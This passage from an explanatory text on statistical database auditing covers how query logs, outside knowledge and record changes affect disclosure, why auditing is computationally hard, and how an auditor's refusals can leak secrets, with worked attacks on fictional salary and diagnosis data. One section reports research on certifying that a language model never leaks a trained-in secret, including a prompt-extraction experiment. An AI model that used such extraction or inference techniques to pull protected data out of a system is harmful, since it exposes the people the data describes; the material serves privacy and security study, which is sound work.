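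The system can pool the logs and treat all its users as a single questioner. This stops collusion through the database, and for sums it saves storage, since one matrix replaces a matrix for each user. But it leaves each researcher with fewer answers. With separate logs, each of the hospital's 500 researchers could in principle receive 9,999 independent answers, while with a pooled log they share 9,999, or about 20 each. Under the overlap rule, all the users of a database of 1,000 records would share ten groups for as long as the records stayed the same.

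Pooling also makes one user's access depend on what other users have asked. The system may refuse to give a researcher the total for the men because someone else once asked about the men and Dodd. A malicious user could deliberately ask such questions to block answers that others need. If several sites hold copies of the database, they must also share their logs before any of them answers, and Adam and Wortmann mention the difficulty of combining user profiles in this setting.

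A compromise is to pool logs only for people who are likely to cooperate, such as members of one research team. Adam and Wortmann describe a design in which the system tracks what each group of users knows, both from past answers and from other sources. They knew of no complete working system based on it. The design would also depend on guessing correctly who talks to whom, and a wrong guess makes the attack possible again.

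### What the questioner learned elsewhere

The administrator can make the auditor account for outside knowledge by adding rows for it. If Engel is asking and he knows his own salary, the auditor adds a row containing only Engel and then checks whether anyone else is exposed. It will refuse to give him the total for the two professors of statistics, because he could subtract his own salary to get Flynn's.

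Accounting for what employees already know is hard to combine with a pooled log. All twelve employees know their own salaries, so an auditor that added all twelve rows would treat every salary as already known. It has to run the test separately for each employee. In effect, it must refuse any answer that would let a questioner form a combination involving only two people, such as the $18K for Dodd and Irons. This protects against any one employee acting alone, but two who share their salaries can still work out a third person's from a total for the three of them.

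Knowledge about the world can be harder to write down. Lipton and Wong (1984) note that users with expert knowledge of a population may know of dependencies between fields that the database does not record, and that other correlations follow from commonly known facts. For example, the auditor releases the $6K total for the college's two students because no combination of answers isolates either of them. But anyone who knows that the college pays all its students the same stipend can infer that Irons and Lord each earn $3K. To counter this, Lipton and Wong recommend that security managers use expert systems and random samples from databases of similar populations. These may uncover many regularities, but nobody can be sure of having found them all.

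Earlier publications cause a simpler version of this problem. If the college printed the women's payroll in its annual report before installing the auditor, the log starts out empty, so the auditor will release the $75K for the women other than Dodd. The administrator can fix this by entering the report as a row, provided somebody remembers the report and knows who was on the payroll when the college compiled it.

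Sometimes the auditor overestimates what the questioner knows. To solve a system of equations, the questioner must know exactly which people each total covers, and Adam and Wortmann, following Denning, think this is rare in practice. The grid attack on Dodd depends on such knowledge, so an auditor may refuse questions that few people could exploit. A tracker works even if the questioner doesn't know who the people are, because its descriptions guarantee that the right ones cancel out.

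### Records that change

The database may have changed since the answers in the log were given. Shieh and Lin give the example of a questioner who asks for an average before and after the system adds a record, and infers the new person's value from the change. If the men's total in the college rises from $104K to $116K when one man joins, he earns $12K. The auditor can catch this by adding a column for him, since the old row and the new row then differ only in that column.

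Departures are harder to handle. Shieh and Lin show that deleting a person's column when he or she leaves can make the auditor report false disclosures or miss real ones. Suppose the system has released the $18K for Dodd and Irons, and Irons then leaves. Without her column, the row appears to cover Dodd alone, so the auditor wrongly reports that Dodd's figure has been disclosed.

Suppose instead that the system has released the five women's total, $90K, and Dodd then leaves. Without her column, the old row covers only Cook, Flynn, Irons and Knapp. When somebody asks for the women's total again, the new row matches the old one, so the auditor treats the question as revealing nothing new and releases $75K. The questioner subtracts this from $90K and learns that Dodd earned $15K.

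So the columns of former employees have to stay, and even a small database's matrix can grow enormous over the years. Chin and Ozsoyoglu avoided the problem by restricting their method to databases that do not change. Shieh and Lin show that the system can safely delete some columns. It follows the connections from a departed person to every question that covered him or her, then to everyone else in those questions, and so on. If everyone it reaches has left, it can discard all of those columns and rows, because no future question can involve them. They also save space by using one column for people whom every question so far has treated alike. If users had asked the college only about men and women as groups, two columns would be enough.

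The basic test can also let someone learn the size of a raise. If Dodd's salary goes from $15K to $17K, the women's total goes from $90K to $92K. The auditor treats her new salary as a new column, so subtracting the old row from the new one leaves a 1 for her new salary and a −1 for her old one. Because the result has two nonzero entries, it isn't a single-person row, and the test permits the answer. But anyone who knows that only Dodd's salary changed can now work out that she got a $2K raise. Shieh and Lin hold that a system should protect such changes as well as the old and new values. It would then have to withhold a routine monthly total whenever exactly one salary in the group had changed, much as Google withholds a row of results that differs from an earlier one by a single user.

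Changes to the data do help researchers in one way, because each new record or value adds an unknown to the equations. The auditor can then give more independent answers than it could about a fixed set of records.

### The same question in other words

An auditor that compared only the wording of questions would be easy to evade. "Male OR NOT computer science" and "NOT (female AND computer science)" are worded differently but cover the same ten people. Audit Expert avoids this problem by converting each description into a row that marks the people it covers, so both descriptions produce the same row.

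The auditor also has to account for different statistics and fields that carry the same information. Averages reveal sums, so it has to log them too. Suppose the college pays 5 percent of each salary into a pension. The contributions total $5,200 for the men and $5,950 for the men and Dodd together. The difference of $750 is 5 percent of $15,000, which is Dodd's salary. If the auditor logs pension contributions separately from salaries, neither log will contain a dangerous combination, but the questioner can still work out Dodd's salary.

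Many databases also accept questions that go well beyond sums. In *Auditing SQL Queries*, Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2008) study how to judge whether a batch of already answered questions in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, is suspicious, given some data that should have stayed confidential. They consider several definitions of "suspicious", which differ in how reliably they detect disclosures and how practical they are to check.

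## How hard is it to compute whether the next answer is safe?

Elimination gives an auditor a quick and exact test for sums over values that can be any real number. But many confidential fields hold yes/no facts, such as whether a patient has an illness. A database stores these as 1 or 0, and a sum over them is a count. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, gives a small case where elimination is not enough. Suppose x, y, z and w are the secret values of four patients, and the system has answered three sums:

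x + y + w = 1

y + z = 1

x + z = 1

If the values can be any real numbers, these answers determine none of them. The last two equations give x = y = 1 − z, and the first then gives w = 2z − 1, so each choice of z gives a different solution. For example, z = 0.6 gives x = y = 0.4 and w = 0.2.

If the values can only be 0 or 1, z must be 1, because z = 0 would make w = −1. Then x = y = 0 and w = 1, so the three counts reveal all four diagnoses. Audit Expert would release all three counts, because no combination of its rows isolates one patient.

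The verdict depends on what the questioner knows about the possible values:

| What the questioner knows | What the three answers tell him |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No exact value |
| The values are whole numbers, perhaps negative | No exact value |
| The values are not negative | x and y lie between 0 and 0.5, z between 0.5 and 1, w between 0 and 1 |
| The values are whole numbers and not negative | All four values |
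| The values are 0 or 1 | All four values |

Extra knowledge about the data can only remove solutions. An auditor that assumes the values can be any real numbers therefore never raises a false alarm about exact compromise, but it can miss some compromises. To catch them all, it has to consider only the values that the questioner thinks are possible, which can take far more computation.

### What "hard" means here

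Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and coNP is the class for which every "no" answer has such a proof.

Deciding whether a set of counts exposes Dodd's record is in coNP. A single other database that gives the same counts but has a different value for her proves that her record is not exposed. Proving exposure means ruling out every such database, and n yes/no records allow up to 2ⁿ candidates.

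A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP, and coNP-hard if it would do so for every problem in coNP. A problem that is hard for a class and also belongs to it is called complete for that class. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any of these hard problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For someone building an auditor, NP-hard and coNP-hard mean much the same, because a method that recognises every "yes" also recognises every "no".

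Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved in *Auditing Boolean Attributes* (2003) that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a set of sums over yes/no values determines anybody's value. Such proofs use reductions, which translate a problem already known to be hard into the new one. *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) gives a short reduction for deciding whether the sums determine a particular person's value. It starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding, given a list of triples of yes/no variables, whether some assignment makes exactly one variable in each triple a "yes".

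Each triple becomes an answered count showing that exactly one of three patients is ill. The reduction then adds a patient whom no count covers. If the puzzle has a solution, she could be ill or healthy, so the counts do not reveal her value. If it has no solution, no database fits the counts, and the formal definition treats her value as determined because no two solutions give her different values. A fast auditor could therefore quickly determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

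The "exposed" cases in this proof could never occur in a truthful system, because its records always fit its answers. Adding the extra patient, u, to every group fixes this. Each count then reports one case among four patients. If u is ill, she is the one case in every group and everybody else is healthy, so a real database could have produced these answers. If u is healthy, exactly one patient in each triple must be ill, which is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. The counts therefore expose u exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

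For example, take patients a, b, c and d and all four triples they can form. Each patient is in three triples, so the total number of cases across the triples must be a multiple of three. But one case in each triple would make a total of four, so the puzzle has no solution. Therefore u must be ill and the other four healthy. Elimination would not detect this, because a value of 0.25 for everyone also fits the four answers.

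The argument takes a few lines for four triples, but for thousands of overlapping triples, no known method is guaranteed to find such an argument, or a solution, in reasonable time.

### Which questions are hard to audit

Safety is easy to check when every query asks for a maximum. Kleinberg and colleagues gave a test for maxima over real numbers, which Shmatikov also sets out. Each answer caps the value of everyone in the group, so a person's lowest cap is the smallest maximum reported for any group that includes him or her. The answers expose a person exactly when some group's maximum is the lowest cap for that person and for nobody else in the group. Everyone else in the group then has a lower cap, so only that person can have the reported value.

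The college's two maxima for statistics, $22K for everyone and $20K for the men, expose Flynn in this way because $22K is the lowest cap only for her. The $20K is the lowest cap for both Engel and Jones, so the answers don't reveal which of them earns it.

Jonsson and Krokhin show that maxima are also easy to audit when a field has a finite list of possible values. If two databases fit the reported maxima, so does a third that takes the larger of the two values for each person. The auditor can therefore test whether Flynn could earn $18K without searching through combinations of salaries. It sets her salary to $18K, gives everyone else the highest value their caps allow, and checks whether each group still reaches its reported maximum.

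Auditing minima alone is easy for the same reason, but auditing maxima and minima together is coNP-complete over yes/no values. A maximum of 1 for three patients means at least one is ill, and a minimum of 0 means at least one is healthy. Raising a value can help satisfy the first condition but violate the second, so setting every value as high as possible no longer works.

Chin, who had helped devise Audit Expert, showed in 1986 that mixing sums and maxima over real numbers also makes auditing NP-hard. The difficulty arises because a sum and a maximum together can limit a salary to two possible values. If two employees earn $25K together and the higher salary is $20K, one earns $20K and the other $5K, but the questioner doesn't know which. Further sums over many such pairs are as hard to audit as counts over a yes/no field, even though the database allows any salary.

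| Answers in the log | Possible values | Deciding whether they determine a value |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | Any real number | Polynomial |
| Maxima alone, or minima alone | Any real number, or a finite list | Polynomial |
| Whether a count is odd or even | Yes/no | Polynomial |
| Sums | Yes/no | coNP-complete |
| Maxima and minima | Yes/no | coNP-complete |
| Medians | Yes/no | coNP-complete |
| Sums and maxima | Any real number | NP-hard |

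The table includes the odd-or-even row because elimination also works in arithmetic that tracks only whether numbers are odd or even. How a database codes its values can also affect how hard auditing is. Jonsson and Krokhin find that the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n values, is easy to audit if the database stores "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, but hard if it stores them as 1 and 2. The answer under the first coding shows only whether the group contains a "no", while under the second it is equivalent to a count, because anyone who knows the group's size can work out how many members are a "yes".

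Partial compromise can be harder to check than exact compromise. For any field with three or more possible values, Jonsson and Krokhin construct types of query for which an auditor can quickly decide whether the answers leave a person only one possible value. For the same types of query, deciding whether the answers leave at most two possible values is coNP-complete.

Choosing the largest safe set of sums is a separate problem. Chin and Ozsoyoglu proved it NP-complete, and it is hard even over real numbers. The problem matters to an agency planning which tables to publish, but an auditor that takes questions in the order they arrive doesn't have to solve it.

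### A fast auditor that refuses too often

The auditor for sums over real numbers decides based on who is in each group, without looking at the salaries. Shmatikov explains why the same policy fails for a yes/no field. Any count might equal the size of the group, which would reveal that everyone in it is a "yes". If an auditor refused every query that could expose somebody, it would have to refuse every count, so a useful auditor has to look at the actual values.

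Kleinberg and colleagues proposed an approximate auditor that does this quickly. It relies on a sufficient condition: the answers reveal nobody's value if every person has a partner with the opposite value who belongs to exactly the same answered groups. Swapping the two partners' values would leave every count unchanged, so the questioner cannot tell who has which value.

Suppose the college records whether each employee has a certain illness. Dodd and Irons are the only two women in computer science, and Dodd has the illness but Irons does not. Any count that selects people only by sex and department includes both of them or neither, so no series of such counts can reveal either one's diagnosis.

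To run the test, the auditor sorts people into classes by which answered groups they belong to, and checks that each class contains at least one "yes" and one "no". This takes little more work than reading the log. But a set of answers can fail the test and still be safe. Suppose two of the five women in the college are ill, and one of the three people in statistics is ill. Flynn is the only person in both groups, so her class cannot contain both a "yes" and a "no", and the auditor will not release both counts. Yet the two counts together would expose nobody. If Flynn is ill, so is one other woman, and both men in statistics are healthy. If she is healthy, two other women and one of the men are ill.

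The unnecessary refusals become more frequent as the log grows, because every new group can split the existing classes. Each class must contain at least two people, so a database of n records can have at most n/2 classes.

SQL auditing involves a similar choice between a strict definition and one that is practical to check. In *Auditing a Batch of SQL Queries*, Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2007) compare two ways of deciding whether a batch of answered queries has revealed private information. Semantic auditing considers the records the database actually holds, and they give a polynomial-time method for it. Syntactic auditing checks whether the batch would be suspicious for some possible contents of the database. They consider this more desirable but prove it NP-hard. In later work, Motwani and colleagues identify a weaker syntactic definition that can be checked efficiently for a large class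 of queries whose conditions are joined only by AND. A system can also run this check before it answers, to prevent disclosures as well as detect them.

### Certifying that a language model will not leak

A developer who wants to guarantee that a language model never reveals a protected string faces a related problem. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, specify a set of permitted prompts, the model's rule for choosing its output, and a test for whether a reply counts as a leak. They treat the model as an explicit program with a bounded running time. If its output does not depend on chance, deciding whether some permitted prompt causes a leak is NP-complete, and certifying that none does is coNP-complete.

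Their proof uses a program that prints the secret exactly when the prompt encodes a solution to a given logic puzzle. Certifying the program as safe then means proving that the puzzle has no solution, while a single leaking prompt is a short proof that the program is unsafe. In database auditing, by contrast, the short proof is for safety, and it consists of another database that fits the same answers.

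Most language models choose words partly at random, so a developer may want to certify that no prompt makes the model leak with a probability above some limit. Feng and Stiller show that this is harder in general. It combines a search over all prompts with a count of the random outcomes for each one, and the count is hard even for a single known prompt.

Certification is easier for some restricted model designs. Feng and Stiller give a polynomial-time method for certain simplified models without randomness. In these models, each position first draws only on a short stretch of nearby text, and then a single attention head, a component that combines information from different positions, draws on the whole prompt. If two layers each draw on the whole prompt, certification becomes coNP-complete again, even with one head per layer. These results concern idealised models, not the ones companies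 deploy.

The researchers also measured how much a limited search misses. They trained fictitious secrets into two open models and tried all 4,096 prompts from a fixed set on each of 48 pairings of a secret with a version of a model. In 30 pairings, at least one prompt extracted the secret. A tester who tried 256 of the prompts at random would, on average, find no leak in 41 percent of those pairings. If only one prompt in the set leaks, the tester must try 3,892 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

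Each case in this work consists of one prompt and one reply, so the theorems do not cover a secret that leaks in pieces over a conversation. In that setting, the developer would also have to consider how the replies combine.

### What hardness means in practice

A hardness proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often real logs contain the complicated overlaps that make auditing slow. For the college's twelve employees, an auditor can try all 2¹² = 4,096 possible sets of yes/no values almost instantly. For 100 patients there are about 10³⁰ sets, too many to try one by one. General-purpose solvers for logic and integer problems can often settle cases of that size without trying every possibility, but they aren't guaranteed to finish in time on every log.

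Some patterns of questions are easy to check even for yes/no data. If each person belongs to at most two answered groups, as in a table that reports only row and column totals, standard matching algorithms can determine in polynomial time whether the counts expose anybody. A system can restrict its users to such patterns. It can also run the partner test first, use an exact solver only if that test fails, and refuse to answer if the solver runs out of time. Honest researchers then lose some safe answers, but the system never releases a count it has not checked.

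The difficulty of this computation does not protect the records from an attacker. He can choose questions whose answers are easy to combine. A tracker, for example, needs only addition and subtraction. He can also save the answers and work on them for months, while the auditor has to decide before it replies and cannot take an answer back.

Hardness also does not rule out building a safe system. Feng and Stiller point out that a trusted filter can guarantee non-leakage by replacing every reply that the leak test flags with a fixed safe one. A model with this filter is easy to certify, even though certifying an arbitrary model is hard. The guarantee covers only leaks that the test recognises.

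The partner test plays a similar role for a database. It rejects some safe answers so that it can provide a quick guarantee about the counts the system releases. But the result of the test depends on the secret values, so a questioner who knows the rule can learn something from a refusal.

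## How can a refusal give away the secret?

The partner test uses the secret values to reach its decision, and so does any auditor that computes the true answer to check whether releasing it would be safe. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) showed that such an auditor's refusals can expose the records it is supposed to protect.

The simplest case has three secret numbers, which can be any real numbers. A questioner asks for the sum, and the auditor answers 15. He then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor refuses. He can now work out that all three numbers are 5.

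If a questioner knows that three numbers add up to 15, he knows the maximum is at least 5. If the maximum is 8, the auditor can safely release it, because the questioner learns that at least one of the numbers is 8 but not which. If the maximum is 5, all three numbers must be 5 for the total to reach 15, so releasing it would expose them all. The auditor refuses only in that case, so the questioner can infer all three numbers from the refusal, just as he could have from the answer.

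The same thing can happen in the college. The two women in mathematics, Cook and Knapp, earn $50K together. If somebody then asks for the higher of their two salaries, the auditor has to refuse, because the answer, $25K, would show that they both earn that amount. The auditor could have given any higher figure, since it would not show which of them earned it. A questioner who knows the auditor's rule therefore learns both salaries from the refusal.

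Shmatikov compares this to Colonel Oliver North's refusal, on his lawyer's advice, to answer a congressional committee's questions about the Iran-Contra arms deal. If a witness refuses to answer only when the truth would hurt him, listeners can infer from his refusal that it would.

By then, researchers had been designing auditors for more than twenty years. Kenthapadi (2006) writes in his doctoral thesis that earlier work had overlooked the problem and that an attacker could use some of the proposed auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in the data. The three researchers put the finding in the title of their journal version, *Denials leak information* (2013). "Denial" is the usual term for an auditor's refusal.

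### An offline test used online

An offline auditor checks whether a finished list of questions and answers reveals anything forbidden. An online auditor has to decide whether to answer each question as it arrives. One natural way to build an online auditor is to have it compute the true answer, add it to the log, run the offline test, and refuse if the test finds a compromise.

The offline test is correct when every question on the list has been answered, but an online auditor also refuses questions, and the test doesn't account for those refusals. Shmatikov illustrates the consequence with the set of all databases that fit what the questioner has seen. Each answer shrinks this set by ruling out the databases that would have given a different answer. A refusal shrinks it too, because the questioner can work out whether the auditor would have refused for each remaining database and discard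 those for which it would have answered.

Infinitely many triples of numbers have a sum of 15. The auditor would refuse to give the maximum for only one of them, so the refusal reveals which triple it is. The auditor's log contains only the sum, which is consistent with all of them.

The leak occurs because the decision to refuse depends on the secret values. Audit Expert's test for sums over real numbers doesn't use those values, so it doesn't have this flaw. The tests for maxima and for counts of yes/no values use the true answers, and Kenthapadi and colleagues devised an attack on each.

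### Finding the highest earner

The attack on maxima uses groups of four people whose values are all different. The college has four professors in computer science and statistics: Adams ($20K), Dodd ($15K), Engel ($18K) and Flynn ($22K). The questioner asks for the highest salary among them, and the auditor answers $22K. The questioner then picks one of the four at random and asks for the highest salary among the other three.

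If he leaves out Flynn, the true answer is $20K. Together with the first answer, it would show that Flynn earns $22K, so the auditor refuses. If he leaves out anybody else, the answer is still $22K and exposes no one, so the auditor gives it. A refusal therefore means that the person he left out is the highest earner, whose salary he already knows.

If the auditor answers, the attacker leaves out another person at random and asks about the remaining two. A refusal again identifies the person he just left out. He has to stop there, because the auditor always refuses a question about one person, whatever that person earns, so the attacker would learn nothing from the refusal.

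He has two chances to remove the highest earner from a group of four, so he succeeds half the time. Each success reveals one value in four, so on average the attack reveals one eighth of the data. In a hospital with 10,000 patients whose values all differ, that is about 1,250 exact values from 2,500 groups. Each group takes 2.75 questions on average, so the whole attack takes just under 7,000.

This procedure works best with groups of four. In a group of m people, the questioner can remove m − 2 of them before he has to stop. He succeeds with probability (m − 2)/m, and success reveals one of the m values, so on average he learns (m − 2)/m² of them. That share is about 11.1 percent for groups of three, 12.5 percent for groups of four and 12 percent for groups of five, and it keeps falling as groups get larger.

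The attack needs no outside knowledge about salaries, but the questioner must be able to choose groups freely. Ties weaken the attack because if two people share the top salary, removing one leaves the maximum unchanged, so the auditor answers.

### Seven questions, seven diagnoses

The attack on yes/no data can expose everybody. Suppose seven patients, x₁ to x₇, have the secret values 0000111, where 0 means healthy and 1 means ill. The questioner asks how many patients in each pair of neighbours are ill. If both are healthy, the count is 0, and if both are ill, it is 2. Either answer would reveal two diagnoses, so the auditor refuses. If only one is ill, the count is 1, and the auditor releases it because it doesn't show which patient is ill.

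| Question | True count | Reply | What the questioner learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | Refusal | x₁ and x₂ are equal |
| x₂ + x₃ | 0 | Refusal | x₂ and x₃ are equal |
| x₃ + x₄ | 0 | Refusal | x₃ and x₄ are equal |
| x₄ + x₅ | 1 | 1 | x₄ and x₅ differ |
| x₅ + x₆ | 2 | Refusal | x₅ and x₆ are equal |
| x₆ + x₇ | 2 | Refusal | x₆ and x₇ are equal |
| x₂ + x₃ + x₆ | 1 | 1 | The string is 0000111 |

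After the six questions about pairs, the questioner knows that the first four patients have the same diagnosis and the last three have the opposite one, so the diagnoses must be either 0000111 or 1111000. He then asks for the number of cases among x₂, x₃ and x₆, which is 1 for the first string and 2 for the second. The auditor answers 1, because according to its log any of the three could be the one who is ill. The questioner now knows all seven diagnoses, although the auditor answered only two of his seven questions.

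The auditor's log contains only x₄ + x₅ = 1 and x₂ + x₃ + x₆ = 1. These equations have 2 × 3 = 6 solutions for the five patients they cover. The other two patients could each be ill or healthy, so 24 databases are possible. An offline audit of the log would find nothing wrong, although the questioner has ruled out 23 of the 24.

The questioner's last question must cover three patients whom the answered pairs do not link to each other and who do not all have the same diagnosis. If he had asked about x₃, x₄ and x₅, the auditor would have refused under either string, because it had already revealed that x₄ and x₅ contain one case between them. He can find three suitable patients unless the auditor refused fewer than two of the pairs or all seven patients have the same diagnosis. The attack therefore fails on 16 of the 128 possible strings and works on the other 112.

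One surviving string is 0101010. Every pair of neighbours differs, so the auditor answers all six questions about pairs. The questioner is again left with the string and its complement. But now the answers link all the patients to one another, so the auditor refuses any question that would separate the two strings, whichever of them is true. The patients are therefore safer here than when the auditor refuses five of the six questions.

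The auditor in this attack needs an exact test for yes/no counts, but the logs are short and simple enough to check by hand. Switching to the faster partner test does not remove the leak. Suppose the first question to the college's auditor is how many women in computer science have the illness. Under the partner test, a refusal means that either Dodd and Irons have the same diagnosis or the other ten employees all share one. Anyone who knows that one of those ten is ill and another is healthy can then conclude that Dodd and Irons have the same diagnosis.

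### Keeping the refusals in the log

An obvious repair is to record what each refusal gives away and take it into account the next time. This would help in an example Shmatikov gives, also due to Nissim. The secret values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must prevent anyone from narrowing a value to a range about one unit wide. The questioner asks for the sum of the first two values, and the auditor refuses. Most sums would have been harmless. A sum of 50, for instance, would leave each value anywhere between 0 and 50. The refusal means the sum is close to 0 or 200, so both values are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100.

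He then asks for the sum of the second and third values. The auditor's log is still empty, so the auditor treats the query as safe and answers 50. The second value can't be 99 or more if it is part of a sum of 50, so the first two values must be between 0 and 1, and the third between 49 and 50. An auditor that had recorded its refusal would have identified this answer as dangerous.

*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes an auditor that derives everything a refusal reveals and uses it, together with past answers, to check each later question. The method covers sums, maxima, minima and deviations, including mixtures of them. It takes more computation because the auditor has to solve a series of optimisation problems.

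A better record of past queries can't undo a refusal that has already exposed somebody. When the three numbers are all 5, the auditor reveals them whether it releases the maximum or refuses. To avoid this, it must also refuse in cases where the answer would have been harmless, so that more than one database could explain the refusal.

Auditors that work with probabilities have the same problem. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* considers a rule that rejects a question if the answer would lead an attacker to assign a probability above 0.15 to the true secret. Suppose the secret is a person's age, and the attacker thinks each age from 21 to 40 has a probability of 0.05. He asks whether the person is under 25. A "no" would leave 16 ages at about 0.06 each, so the system would answer. A "yes" would leave four ages at 0.25 each, so the system would reject the question.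 The rejection tells the attacker that the person is under 25, so he assigns 0.25 to the true age, which is above the limit.

### Refusing at random

The auditor could try to hide its necessary refusals among unnecessary ones. Suppose it refuses every dangerous question and also refuses each harmless question with probability p. A refusal then no longer proves that the answer was dangerous, but it still raises the odds by a factor of 1/p.

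How much this helps depends on what the questioner believed beforehand. Suppose he thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the three numbers adding up to 15 are all equal, and the auditor refuses one harmless question in ten. Out of 100 such cases, the auditor refuses in the one dangerous case and in about ten harmless ones. A refusal therefore raises his estimate from 1 percent to about 9 percent. If the auditor refused only dangerous questions, a refusal would make him certain.

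Random refusals protect the pairs of patients much less. If a pair is as likely to match as to differ, and the auditor refuses half of all harmless questions, the patients match in two out of three refusals. If the auditor makes a new random choice each time, the questioner can repeat the question. One answer proves that the patients differ. After five refusals in a row, the odds that they match are 32 to 1, a probability of 97 percent. Refusals never make him completely certain, so an auditor that checked only for exact compromise would count the scheme as a success.

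The auditor can store its decision and repeat it whenever the same question comes back. The questioner then has to reword the question, for example by asking how many patients are healthy instead of how many are ill. An auditor for simple counts can recognise such rewordings, but in a language as rich as SQL, no program can always tell whether two queries are equivalent.

Even with simple counts, the questioner can disguise a question by padding it, much as he would with a tracker. He knows from an earlier answer that x₄ and x₅ contain one case between them. If he asks about x₁, x₂, x₄ and x₅, the count is one more than the count for x₁ and x₂. An auditor that stores one decision per group treats this as a new group and makes a new random choice, which gives him another independent piece of evidence about x₁ and x₂. To prevent this, the auditor would have to check whether each new question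 is equivalent to an old one, given everything it has already answered.

A larger p makes each refusal less informative but denies honest researchers more answers. At p = 0.5 they lose half of the answers they could safely have had, and the attacker still learns something from every refusal. A refusal reveals nothing only at p = 1, when the auditor refuses the question whatever the true answer is.

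## Can refusals be made to reveal nothing?

A refusal reveals nothing if the auditor would have refused whatever the records contained. Kenthapadi and colleagues turned this into a design rule. They call an auditor simulatable if it uses only the new question and the earlier questions and answers to decide whether to answer, without looking at the records or the true answer to the new question.

Shmatikov explains the term "simulatable" with an imaginary program, the simulator, which receives the same questions and past answers as the auditor but has no access to the database. The auditor is simulatable if such a program can reproduce its decisions. The questioner has the same information as the simulator, so he could run the program himself and predict each refusal before asking. If the auditor decides partly at random, he can predict only the probability of a refusal. But that probability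 is the same for every database that fits the answers he has, so a refusal doesn't help him tell those databases apart.

Suppose again that three secret numbers add up to 15 and somebody asks for the largest. An answer of 5 would fit the sum and expose all three numbers, so a simulatable auditor refuses even if the true maximum is 8. The questioner can no longer conclude from a refusal that the numbers are all 5. The auditor also doesn't need to log its refusals, because they follow from the rest of the log.

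Audit Expert's test for sums over real numbers meets the definition because it uses only the membership of each group, never the values. This assumes that the questioner knows who is in each group, or at least that membership is not secret. Suppose the college has released the women's total salary and somebody asks for the total for the healthy women. The auditor has to refuse if exactly one of the five women is ill, because subtraction would give her salary, or if exactly one is healthy, because the total would be her salary. If two are ill, it can answer. A refusal therefore reveals something about the women's diagnoses, even though the auditor never looked at a salary.

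Simulatability concerns only what refusals reveal. An auditor that answers every question is simulatable but protects nobody. A rule that stops after a set number of answers is also simulatable, because it doesn't depend on the records. To protect the records, the auditor still needs a test for dangerous answers, and it must apply that test to every answer the records might produce.

### Auditing maxima without looking at the answer

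A maximum over real numbers has infinitely many possible values, but Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that an auditor needs to test only a few of them. Whether a new maximum exposes somebody depends on how it compares with the earlier ones, not on its exact size. If the earlier answers were 8 and 10, a new answer of 8.5 would expose somebody only if 9.7 would too, so the auditor can test 9 instead of every value between 8 and 10.

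The auditor sorts the distinct answers it has already given. The candidates it tests are those answers, the midpoint between each neighbouring pair, one value below the smallest and one above the largest. With m distinct past answers, there are m + (m − 1) + 2 = 2m + 1 candidates, so 100 distinct answers require 201 tests.

The auditor treats each candidate in turn as the answer and runs the earlier test for maxima, which compares each group's maximum with its members' lowest caps. If some answered group has no member whose lowest cap equals its maximum, the candidate contradicts the log and the auditor discards it. The auditor refuses the question if any remaining candidate would expose somebody. Otherwise it computes and releases the true answer.

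Suppose the auditor has reported that the largest of five values, x₁ to x₅, is 10, and that the largest of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is 8. Somebody now asks for the larger of x₃ and x₄.

| Candidate answer | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| 7 | x₅ = 10 |
| 8 | x₅ = 10 |
| 9 | x₄ = 9 and x₅ = 10 |
| 10 | x₄ = 10 |
| 11 | Impossible, since no value exceeds 10 |

Every possible answer exposes somebody, so the auditor refuses.

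If the largest of x₁, x₂ and x₃ had been 10, the only past answer would be 10 and the candidates would be 9, 10 and 11. Again, 11 is impossible. If the answer were 10, several people might have that value. If it were 9, then x₃ or x₄ would be 9 and x₁ or x₂ would be 10, but the questioner couldn't tell which. Neither answer would expose anyone, so the auditor would answer. In deciding, the auditor uses no information about the records except the earlier answers, which the questioner has already seen.

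This rule defeats the search for the highest earner. After learning that the highest salary among Adams, Dodd, Engel and Flynn is $22K, the questioner asks about three of them. An answer below $22K would reveal that the person he left out earns $22K, so the auditor refuses whichever three he picks. If he asks about only two of them, the auditor answers, because a lower figure would leave two people who might earn $22K.

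### The price in lost answers

The older auditor would have answered three of the four possible questions about three professors, while the simulatable auditor answers none. It refuses even harmless questions so that no one can tell which refusals were necessary.

Some combinations of statistics become unavailable. A researcher can get any group's average or its maximum, for example, but not both. Someone who has the five women's total of $90K can't get the highest salary among them, because an answer of $18K would reveal that all five earn the same. This holds even though the true answer, $25K, would have exposed nobody.

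If everyone knows a limit on the values, a simulatable auditor that takes it into account must refuse every question about a total, under the rule that no possible answer may fix a value. Salaries can't be negative, for example, so a total of zero would show that every salary in the group is zero. The auditor must therefore refuse the first question. The log then stays empty, so it must refuse the next one for the same reason, and so on. Counts of yes/no values have the same problem.

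An auditor can prevent exact compromise without being simulatable. Suppose that, after giving the sum of 15, it reports the largest number if it is 6 or more and refuses otherwise. From a refusal, the questioner can infer that every number is less than 6 and therefore more than 3. Many combinations remain possible, so the questioner cannot determine any of the numbers. This auditor answers in most of the cases in which the simulatable one refuses, but its refusals reveal information, so it has to record them and use them in later checks.

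Lu, Vaidya, Atluri and Li take this route in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (INFORMS Journal on Computing, 2014). Their auditor has to solve convex optimisation problems, for which good general methods exist. The approach makes sense if the administrator cares only about exact values or narrow ranges and can tolerate small leaks. A simulatable auditor is easier to trust, because nobody has to calculate what its refusals reveal.

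### Limiting how far the odds may move

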